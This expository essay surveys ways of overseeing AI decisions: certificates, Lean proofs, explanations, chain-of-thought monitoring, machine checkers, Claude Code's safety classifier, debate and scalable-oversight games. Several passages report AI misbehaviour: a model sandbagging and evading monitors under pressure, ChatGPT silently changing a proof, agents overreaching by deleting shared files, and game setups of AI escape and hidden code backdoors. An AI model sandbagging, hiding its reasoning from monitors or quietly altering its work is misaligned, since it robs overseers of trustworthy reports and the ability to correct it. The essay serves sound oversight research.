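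Some regulators already require practice. Gan and Gan report that an American reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence, and that an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. These rules do not guarantee practice at the right task, because a pilot can use automation for much of a flight. In 2016, government auditors found that the American aviation regulator could not readily determine how often pilots flew by hand.

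The claims office could also use its audits as practice. If examiners decide the sampled claims before seeing the system's verdicts, and later learn which answers were right, they keep using the skills they would need if the system stopped.

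## Decisions that come with proofs or explanations

An examiner who sees only a verdict and a one-line reason has little to check, but a system could give her more. Some answers are easier to check than to find, though Bainbridge assumes that checking an answer means finding it again. Most people need several minutes to find two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anybody with a pencil can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 works.

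This objection holds no matter how far the system outperforms the person, but few of the decisions people want to oversee are like multiplication.

### Certificates

A certificate is extra output that lets a checker confirm an answer with less work than finding it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that produce a certificate with every answer. Such a program takes an input *x* and returns an answer *y* and a certificate *w*. A person or a short program then checks whether *w* proves that *y* is the right answer for *x*.

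Suppose a manager wants to split her staff into two teams while keeping certain pairs of colleagues apart. She can draw this as a graph, with a dot for each person and a line between each pair she has to separate. The split is possible if she can colour every dot red or green so that no line joins two dots of the same colour.

If the answer is yes, the certificate is a colouring, and she checks it by looking at each line once. If the answer is no, the certificate is a loop with an odd number of lines. Say she has to separate Ana from Ben, Ben from Carla, Carla from Dev, Dev from Eva, and Eva from Ana. If Ana is red, Ben has to be green, Carla red, Dev green and Eva red. Eva and Ana are then both red, but they have to be separated, so the split is impossible whatever the manager does with everyone else.

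A certifying algorithm can find the answer like this:

1. Colour any dot red.
2. Give each uncoloured neighbour of a coloured dot the opposite colour, and record which dot its colour came from. Repeat until every dot has a colour, starting afresh in any part of the graph that the lines don't reach.
3. Look at every line. If its two ends always differ, output the colouring.
4. If a line joins two dots of the same colour, follow the records back from both dots until the trails meet. The trails and the line form an odd loop, so output that.

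McConnell and colleagues point out that the manager only has to understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring. She doesn't need to know any of these steps, or even that an odd loop always exists when a colouring doesn't. She can be certain of the answer even if she couldn't understand the program's methods.

With two colours, finding the answer is also quick. With three, nobody knows a method that is quick for every large graph, but checking a proposed colouring still takes only one look at each line. A valid three-colouring still proves that the answer is yes, but no known kind of short certificate proves every no. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes the same problem in mazes, where a route to the exit proves that one exists, but a route that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is none.

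### What the checker still has to trust

The manager no longer has to trust the program, but she still relies on her list of pairs who shouldn't work together. If a pair is missing from the list, the certificate can be valid even though those two people share a team. She also has to trust whatever checks the certificate.

Checkers can be wrong too. Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began the LEDA software library in 1989, and an early version of one program wrongly reported that some graphs could not be drawn without crossing lines. Around 1995 they adopted certificates and rewrote all the library's algorithms. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reports that nobody then found an error in the graph algorithms for several years, despite heavy use.

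The programmers had thought the checkers were simple enough to be obviously correct. One checker tested matchings, which pair up as many people as possible without using anybody twice. When researchers tried to prove this checker correct, they discovered that it never tested whether the input allowed the pairs in the matching. The flaw was easy to fix. Proving the 330-line program that finds the matchings correct seemed likely to take one person several years, so the researchers left it for another decade.

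### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical theorem's certificate is its proof, but experts can take months to check a long one. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, does the checking mechanically. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic and what is already established. Abdulaziz and colleagues explain that a fault in the larger tools built around Isabelle's kernel cannot make Isabelle accept a false theorem, because every proof has to pass through the kernel.

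The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what people wanted to prove. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts names, with a proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always outputs an empty list meets that requirement, and a proof assistant would accept the proof. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input. Reading the formal statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, but the reader has to know what the statement should be.

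In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI said the solution took about 88 hours to develop and 17 to formalise and verify, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. It published a paper and Lean code, and people naturally assumed that both contained the same proof.

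*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the written proof and its Lean version are not quite the same. The written proof limits the size of a function by using four more derivatives (rates of change) than the result covers. The Lean theorem needs five, which makes it a weaker claim, and its proof is different. Another estimate in the Lean code also differs from the written one in both its bound and its argument.

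A simpler example of theirs shows how this can happen. They gave ChatGPT a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, along with a wrong proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and that product is −1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT switched to the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without flagging the change. Lean accepted the formal proof, which was sound, but the original proof was still wrong.

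Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two proofs. Anyone building on an intermediate result from the paper still has to check that result separately.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text. People can still compare a single paper with its code. *Unit* (2026) proposes making that easier by giving each idea in the text one formal definition and each step one formal counterpart, but it doesn't claim that this tests whether the text and code match.

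### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation.

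For these results, a successful Lean check is very good evidence that the formal theorem is true. Mathematicians still have to read the statement and its definitions to see whether it is the theorem they care about. More than half of the main results lack even this assurance.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one, and the other two depended on that manuscript. It also revised fourteen others (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). OpenAI had warned that unformalised results might contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and told *New Scientist* that seven seemed relevant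 to him and only one had a Lean check.

For the rest, mathematicians have to read the proofs, and some are very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who said he would have rejected the paper on one of his favourite problems if he had received it as a journal editor. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a result about the Yang–Mills theory used in physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so nobody else can check it.

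### Decisions that have no certificate

Mathematics is the most favourable case because a proof can settle the question completely, whereas a forecast has no such proof. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that get the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, and nothing in the applications could have shown which borrower would default. A bank can certify that its model used the right income figures and calculated correctly, but it needs many past outcomes to show that the model's forecasts are good.

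Trade-offs between values also can't be certified as correct. An insurer could prove that its 30-day deadline is the best one, assuming a certain amount of fraud and a certain weight on the hardship of honest people who claim late. The proof would not show that the weight was right. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from psychology between "intellective" tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, and "judgmental" ones, which don't. Many of the decisions that people most want to oversee are partly judgmental.

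Open-ended plans are also hard to prove best, because nobody can list all the alternatives. Suppose a maze has three exits, and a program picks one as the nearest. Drawing the route to that exit doesn't prove the choice is right, though drawing the shortest routes to all three would help a great deal. A coding agent that proposes to rebuild a company's website could have proposed any number of other plans. Tests can show that the new pages load and the payment form works, but not whether the company would have been better off with a different plan or no new website.

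### Citing the clause and the document

An insurance office can verify some parts of a claims decision but not others. Suppose the system refuses to pay for a flooded kitchen and cites the clause that ends cover when premiums stop, along with the bank record of the last premium, paid in March. The examiner opens both, confirms that the system has described them correctly, and compares the dates with the date of the flood. If the system has invented the clause, she will find out when she looks for it. The check takes her two minutes instead of ten, and she doesn't need to be as good as the system at judging claims.

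The file may contain relevant documents that the references leave out, such as a letter in which the bank admits that it failed to send the premiums. Payments are also harder to certify than refusals, because one valid exclusion can justify a refusal, but a payment is right only if no exclusion applies. The system could list each exclusion with the document that rules it out, but no document rules out fraud, and the examiner has to trust that the documents are genuine.

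If 6,000 of the day's 10,000 claims depend on a clause and a document, 25 examiners could check those at two minutes each. The other 4,000 might include claims for back injuries on which two doctors disagree. An examiner could use references to find the relevant parts of the medical file, but she would still have to weigh the evidence herself.

### When explanations help

An explanation gives reasons for a decision, and people often hope that it will also let them check the decision, as a certificate does. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. For example, a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to verify where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted phrases in a film review are not enough to verify whether the reviewer liked the film, because the phrases that influenced the system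 may be the few positive ones in a negative review.

They tested this idea against published experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. Their table contains 29 comparisons, which divide as follows:

| Does the explanation let people verify the answer? | Person with AI beat both alone | Beat both, but also without the explanation | Did not beat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
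| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The successes included mazes with a highlighted route and trivia questions with a supporting rationale. The failures included pretrial detention, lending and fraud detection, where the explanation usually showed which features had influenced the AI.

The match is almost suspiciously good, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification when they could already read the experiments' results. A fairer test would classify the explanations before running the experiments.

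Some evidence also counts against the strict form of Fok and Weld's claim. An explanation can help someone reject an answer without verifying it, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld accept that very obvious flaws in explanations have helped people in some studies. They think such cases are rare, because an AI can have a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a correct one. A person who notices the bad reason may then reject the correct answer.

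In a more recent study of generative AI, from October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. This result is harder to interpret than the earlier evidence because it compares people using AI with people working alone. If the AI is better than they are, an explanation that merely persuades them to agree will produce the same improvement. The finding was also exploratory.

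Real verification can be valuable even when the AI is usually wrong. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI identifies only 10% of images correctly, but people can tell perfectly when it is right. Someone who gets 80% right on her own will accept the AI's correct answers and do the other 90% of images herself, for a total of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

The same applies when the AI is better than the person. Certificates are hard to produce, but if every right verdict in the claims office came with one that the examiner could check without mistakes, she would pass the 9,900 right verdicts and stop the 100 wrong ones. Even if she then decided those 100 claims afresh with her usual error rate of 5%, only about five mistakes would remain. She would never flag a right decision, so she would meet the override condition however high its threshold.

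### Computers that people can follow

With a certificate, the examiner can check an answer without knowing how the system reached it. Bainbridge's remedy is a computer whose methods and pace the operator can follow, which lets the examiner retrace its steps. The examiner might discover, for instance, that the system used the date of the report as the date of the flood.

The lost performance can outweigh this benefit. Suppose the office replaces its system with one that applies written rules in a fixed order, and the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, or from 100 mistakes a day to 300. If examiners catch 95% of the 300, 15 remain. The office then does worse than it did with the old system and no overseer if examiners also spoil more than 85 of the 9,700 right decisions. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, they would spoil 485.

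The remedy can still be worthwhile if following the steps makes her objections much more accurate. She is unlikely to be mistaken about a wrong date, for example, because it is a specific fact. But the experiments that Fok and Weld reviewed gave little reason to expect this in general. People did not make significantly better decisions with models they could read directly than with opaque models that were explained afterwards.

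In 2024, researchers at OpenAI tried to get some of the same benefit through training. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues had one language model, the prover, solve school mathematics problems while a smaller model, the verifier, judged the solutions. They rewarded the prover in one role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in another for wrong solutions that fooled it. They repeatedly retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution.

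People with little time also became better at judging the solutions that the prover wrote in its honest role. But the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, a drop in performance that the researchers called a legibility tax. The method needed problems with known answers, so its success on school mathematics is weak evidence that it would work for forecasts or plans.

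### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a long text, called a chain of thought, while they work on a problem. Someone can use this text to check an answer even if the model reached the answer another way, because a calculation with correct steps gives a correct answer. But to tell whether an AI agent is deliberately breaking its instructions, they need the text to reflect what is driving the agent's actions.

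Monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought has become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on certain sabotage tasks.

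These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing, so they are evidence of what the model can do, not of how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and overall found it less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Still, The Stack reports that Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring this reasoning has "no good substitute now" and that the decline deeply worried him.

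The text is therefore most useful when it reveals a problem. If an agent writes that it will skip a required security check, the overseer has good reason to stop it. She learns much less from text that contains nothing suspicious, especially if the model can control what it writes. OpenAI says the results show the need for ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

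## Machines that check other machines

A person can't re-decide all 10,000 of the day's claims, but a machine checker can, and it checks the last claim as thoroughly as the first. Bainbridge wrote that because nobody can watch for rare faults for long, an automatic alarm that makes a sound has to do it.

Bainbridge asks who will notice if the alarm isn't working. The operator probably won't if it has worked well for a long time. Making operators write the readings in a log doesn't help much, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. For rare events that operators must notice quickly, she recommends artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", though the second alarm can fail too.

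### What can end the regress

Jarmak treats a checker that doesn't run and a checker that runs but judges badly as separate problems. A checker that stopped at midnight flags nothing, which looks the same on a screen as a night without mistakes. Gan and Gan note that code can compile even when the software that scans it for flaws has failed to analyse it, so production can continue without the check. The claims office can prevent this quite easily if its checker issues a receipt for every claim it examines and the payment system holds any claim without one. A very short program can enforce this fixed limit.

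Bad judgement is harder to detect. One approach is to make each checker simpler than the system it checks, until the last one is simple enough for engineers to verify fully. This works for checking certificates and enforcing a cap on payments, but a checker that judges back injuries can't be much simpler than the system it checks.

The office can also test the checker on cases with known answers. If it submits 100 claims that it knows the system decided wrongly, and the checker flags 90, the checker probably catches between about 82% and 95% of such claims. The person running the test doesn't need to be good at judging claims. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That problem doesn't arise with a machine checker, so the office can test it every night. The result applies only to the kinds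 of mistakes in the test.

Outcomes can reveal the other kinds of error. When the plumber's dated invoice arrives, it shows the refusal was wrong, even if ten machines approved it.

Without outcomes or known answers, the office can only compare one checker with another. Software tests are a common kind of machine checker, and *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) counts 6,973 changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites, that had passed their tests. A stricter set of verdicts rejected 1,162 of them, or 16.7%. Some of the stricter verdicts might also be wrong, and a third checker's agreement with one side would not settle which was right. Jarmak gives the extreme example of two automated graders that pass everything and therefore agree 100% of the time.

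### Two checkers with the same test score

Suppose the claims office buys a checker that catches 90% of the mistakes in its tests and has a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. If its errors are independent of the system's, it catches 90 of the day's 100 mistakes and misses 10. It also flags about 40 of the 9,900 correct decisions.

Now suppose the supplier trained the checker on the same past claims as the system, and it shares the system's blind spot on 80 of the 100 mistakes. It catches 90% of the other 20, which is 18, so 82 remain. What the office should do with the flags depends on which checker it has:

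| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Right decisions flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Mistakes left if the office reverses every flagged decision | 50 | 122 |
| Mistakes left if an examiner re-decides every flagged claim | about 17 | about 85 |

Automatic reversal reduces mistakes only if the checker's hit rate is more than 99 times its false-alarm rate. The independent checker's ratio is 225, so reversal helps. The checker with the shared blind spot has a ratio of 45, so reversal leaves the office with more mistakes than it would have with no checker.

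The examiner helps in both cases, even though she would do harm by re-deciding all 10,000 claims. She is less accurate than the system on claims in general, but the system is wrong on 90 of the 130 claims that the independent checker flags. The work would take three examiners. The figures assume that she is as accurate on flagged claims as on others, which may be optimistic because flagged claims are probably harder.

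The office may not realise that its checker shares the system's blind spot. The checker caught 90% of the test mistakes, and the examiners confirm about 18 real ones a day, so the office would divide 18 by 0.9 and estimate that the system makes only 20 mistakes a day, an error rate of 0.2%. The real rate is 1%, and only an audit of the claims that the checker passed would correct the estimate.

### How often language models make the same mistake

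An organisation might hope to avoid shared blind spots by using a checker from a different company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions, and looked at how often two models that both got a question wrong had picked the same wrong answer:

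| Collection of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them on different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An office that replaces its system and its checker with more accurate models might therefore find that their remaining mistakes overlap more.

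These percentages do not show how many mistakes a checker would miss in the claims office. A claim there has only one wrong verdict, so two models that both get it wrong always agree. The office has to measure how often both models get the same claim wrong, using its own claims.

Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models, counting an answer as right if it matched the grader's own. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they gave credit for mistakes they shared. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked a right answer wrong whenever their own answer was wrong. A machine that checks decisions by making them again therefore has the same difficulty as the examiner when the system it checks outperforms it.

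Taking a vote among many models doesn't reliably solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reports that when 15 models answered legal questions, the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote can't identify which model to believe. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

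### The checker in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* set out the design of the automated check that stands in for most approval prompts. It works like this:

1. Reading and searching files go ahead unchecked. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to a classifier, a language model that first gives a quick "yes" or "no" to blocking the action. Its instructions are to block if in doubt.
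3. If the answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning in writing. The action goes ahead if the classifier now allows it.
4. If it is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not influence the classifier to make a bad decision. It removed the results because a web page or file may contain planted instructions, and a separate program scans the results before the agent reads them. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it received this material. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous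 actions but also blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

A drawback of this choice is that if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented.

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic made both the agent and its checker. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this is a reason to expect the two to share mistakes. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier may reduce the overlap, since the classifier can't adopt faulty reasoning it doesn't see. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with a classifier from another company.

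It does give results for each stage:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 10,000 real | 52 real | 1,000 invented |
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overreaching action, such as deleting shared files after a vague request to tidy up, goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the quick first stage had caught.

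The 0.4% figure is fairly precise for the people tested, who were Anthropic's own employees. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on about nine misses among 52 actions, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreaching actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might miss more of those.

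The classifier has a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a ratio of about 208. If wrongly blocking an action did as much harm as missing an overreaching one, blocking would be worthwhile only if at least one in about 200 of the actions checked were overreaching. But a wrong block usually just makes the agent try once more, while a wrong deletion can destroy a week of somebody's work, so the classifier is probably worth having even if overreaching actions are much rarer than that.

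In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The user knows what she meant, so she could correct both machines here even if she is worse at programming than they are. But asking her every time would bring back the frequent requests that people approve without reading.

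Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, though few testers in its later experiment seem to have done that. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive sessions started with the classifier on under every subscription plan.

### Setting an alarm for the person who answers it

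In many workplaces, a checker only alerts a person, who investigates and decides. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement for factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms. In their model, the automatic monitor and the person each receive imperfect, partly overlapping evidence about the process. The monitor sounds an alarm when its evidence passes a threshold, and the person then looks at the data and confirms or rejects the alarm.

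Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the monitor the best balance of hits and false alarms by itself. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold is not the best one for the monitor and the person together. The claims office can see why by comparing two settings of an invented checker, used with an examiner who gets 5% of flagged claims wrong:

| | Cautious setting | Sensitive setting |
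|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.4% | 2% |
| Claims flagged a day | 100 | 293 |
| Mistakes left if the office reverses every flagged decision | 80 | 203 |
| Mistakes left if an examiner re-decides every flagged claim | 45 | 20 |

The cautious setting is better for a checker that acts alone. If an examiner reviews what the checker flags, the sensitive setting is better, because she can throw out most of the false alarms but never sees the mistakes that the checker passes. Claude Code's quick stage is deliberately oversensitive for a similar reason, though a slower machine reviews what it flags.

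The best setting also depends on how busy the examiner is. At ten minutes a claim, the sensitive setting requires about six examiners and the cautious setting about two. With only two examiners, the sensitive setting leaves about three minutes for each flagged claim, and they may no longer get 95% of them right. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could gain a great deal by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload.

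Their analysis takes the person's competence as given, but real operators may respond badly to the alarm. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that people tend to disregard imperfect automated aids even when the advice would help. People can also rely on an aid too much, which is known as automation bias. Gan and Gan cite research in which people, including experts, missed problems because the aid had not flagged them.

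### Critics and debates

An alarm shows the examiner which claim to look at, but not what is wrong with it. An AI critic also lists possible faults. If it flags that the system confused two scans, she can compare the scans instead of reading the whole medical file. But a critic can raise a plausible objection to a correct decision, and she then has to judge the objection.

In debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. Suppose one model argues that a claimant's back injury is old and cites a scan from 2019. The other replies that the scan shows a different part of the spine, and points to the page that shows this. The judge has to read only that page. If the models also disagree about the page, they can keep narrowing the dispute until they reach a point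 the judge can settle.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the theory behind this. If both debaters argue perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with limited memory but unlimited time. Computer scientists believe that many of these problems are far too hard for the judge to solve alone. But a real debater may miss the flaw in a false argument, or the dispute may end at a point that only an expert could settle.

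*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises early experiments, from 2023 and 2024, in which judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. A real system usually argues for the answer it would give anyway, which is often right. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with an adviser of this kind, using weak language models as judges, and found that debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy. Debate helped when the stronger model was wrong, but the judges did worse when it was right.

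Recchia and colleagues ran two studies of their own with human judges, who knew that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People answered alone, then questioned an AI model and answered again:

| | Right answers |
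|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People after questioning the model | 71% |
| The model alone | 75% |

In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the people read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it, much like a one-round debate. This group got 73% right and the others 69%, which was not a clear improvement. The group did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

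Some people caught the model's mistakes by getting it to contradict itself. They didn't need expertise in law or Lojban to do this, but the method would not work on a model whose wrong answers were consistent.

For the second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 such questions each. For each one, they read GPT-4's reasoning and answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4 as a mild critique of its own work. Freelancers with the list got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the listed points were likely to help.

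People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms three true statements in a wrong answer may come to trust its conclusion. Offering some of the freelancers a $15 bonus for each right answer did not prevent this.

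Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also got 73% right. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people in the main study. The group was very small, and two others in it did badly, but the result fits the advice that overseers should form their own view before seeing the system's.

Recchia and colleagues used older models and short questions, and tested only a simple form of each method. Still, they knew of no published experiment in which a more elaborate method had beaten letting people consult a leading model about its own answer. They also re-examined an earlier study, in which people with an AI assistant had outperformed both the assistant and people alone. On factual questions, longer conversations were associated with fewer correct answers. People may have done well mainly by answering what they knew and deferring to the assistant on the rest.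 That is a sensible way to use knowledge the assistant lacks, but it will help less as models gain more of that knowledge.

### When the checker is much weaker than the system

If people can't check a very capable model, a trusted model that is somewhat weaker might be able to. That model would need a checker too, so developers could build a chain in which each model checks a slightly stronger one, starting with a model that people can check themselves. The chain works only if every check in it works, so a chain of four checks that each work 90% of the time would work only about 66% of the time.

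Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of success depends on the gap in ability. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in eleven. The models' general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. The models then played four games, some as overseers and others as opponents trying to defeat oversight:

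- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge who has not read the source text decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, and a third model narrates what happens.

In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents did no better than weaker ones. In Mafia, both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers, who were the overseers, improved faster. In Backdoor Code, opponents improved much faster than overseers, because stronger opponents were better at writing programs whose hidden faults worked. Overseers caught working faults about as often whoever had written them, so the stronger opponents were not better at hiding them.

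Engels and colleagues fitted lines to these results and calculated how often a chain with the best number of links would control a model 400 points above the first overseer:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues also question the encouraging trend in Debate. Engels and colleagues kept the difficulty of the questions the same, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers rather than been better at judging arguments. Such knowledge would not help with questions the judge could not answer alone, which are the ones where an overseer most needs the debate.

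All four estimates are extrapolations. The models in the experiments had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so no overseer faced an opponent 400 points above it. In the Backdoor Code games the models played, even the strongest opponents won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers. The estimate of 10% assumes that the fitted lines continue well beyond those games and that the links in a chain fail independently. A mistake that all the models share could go undetected at every link.
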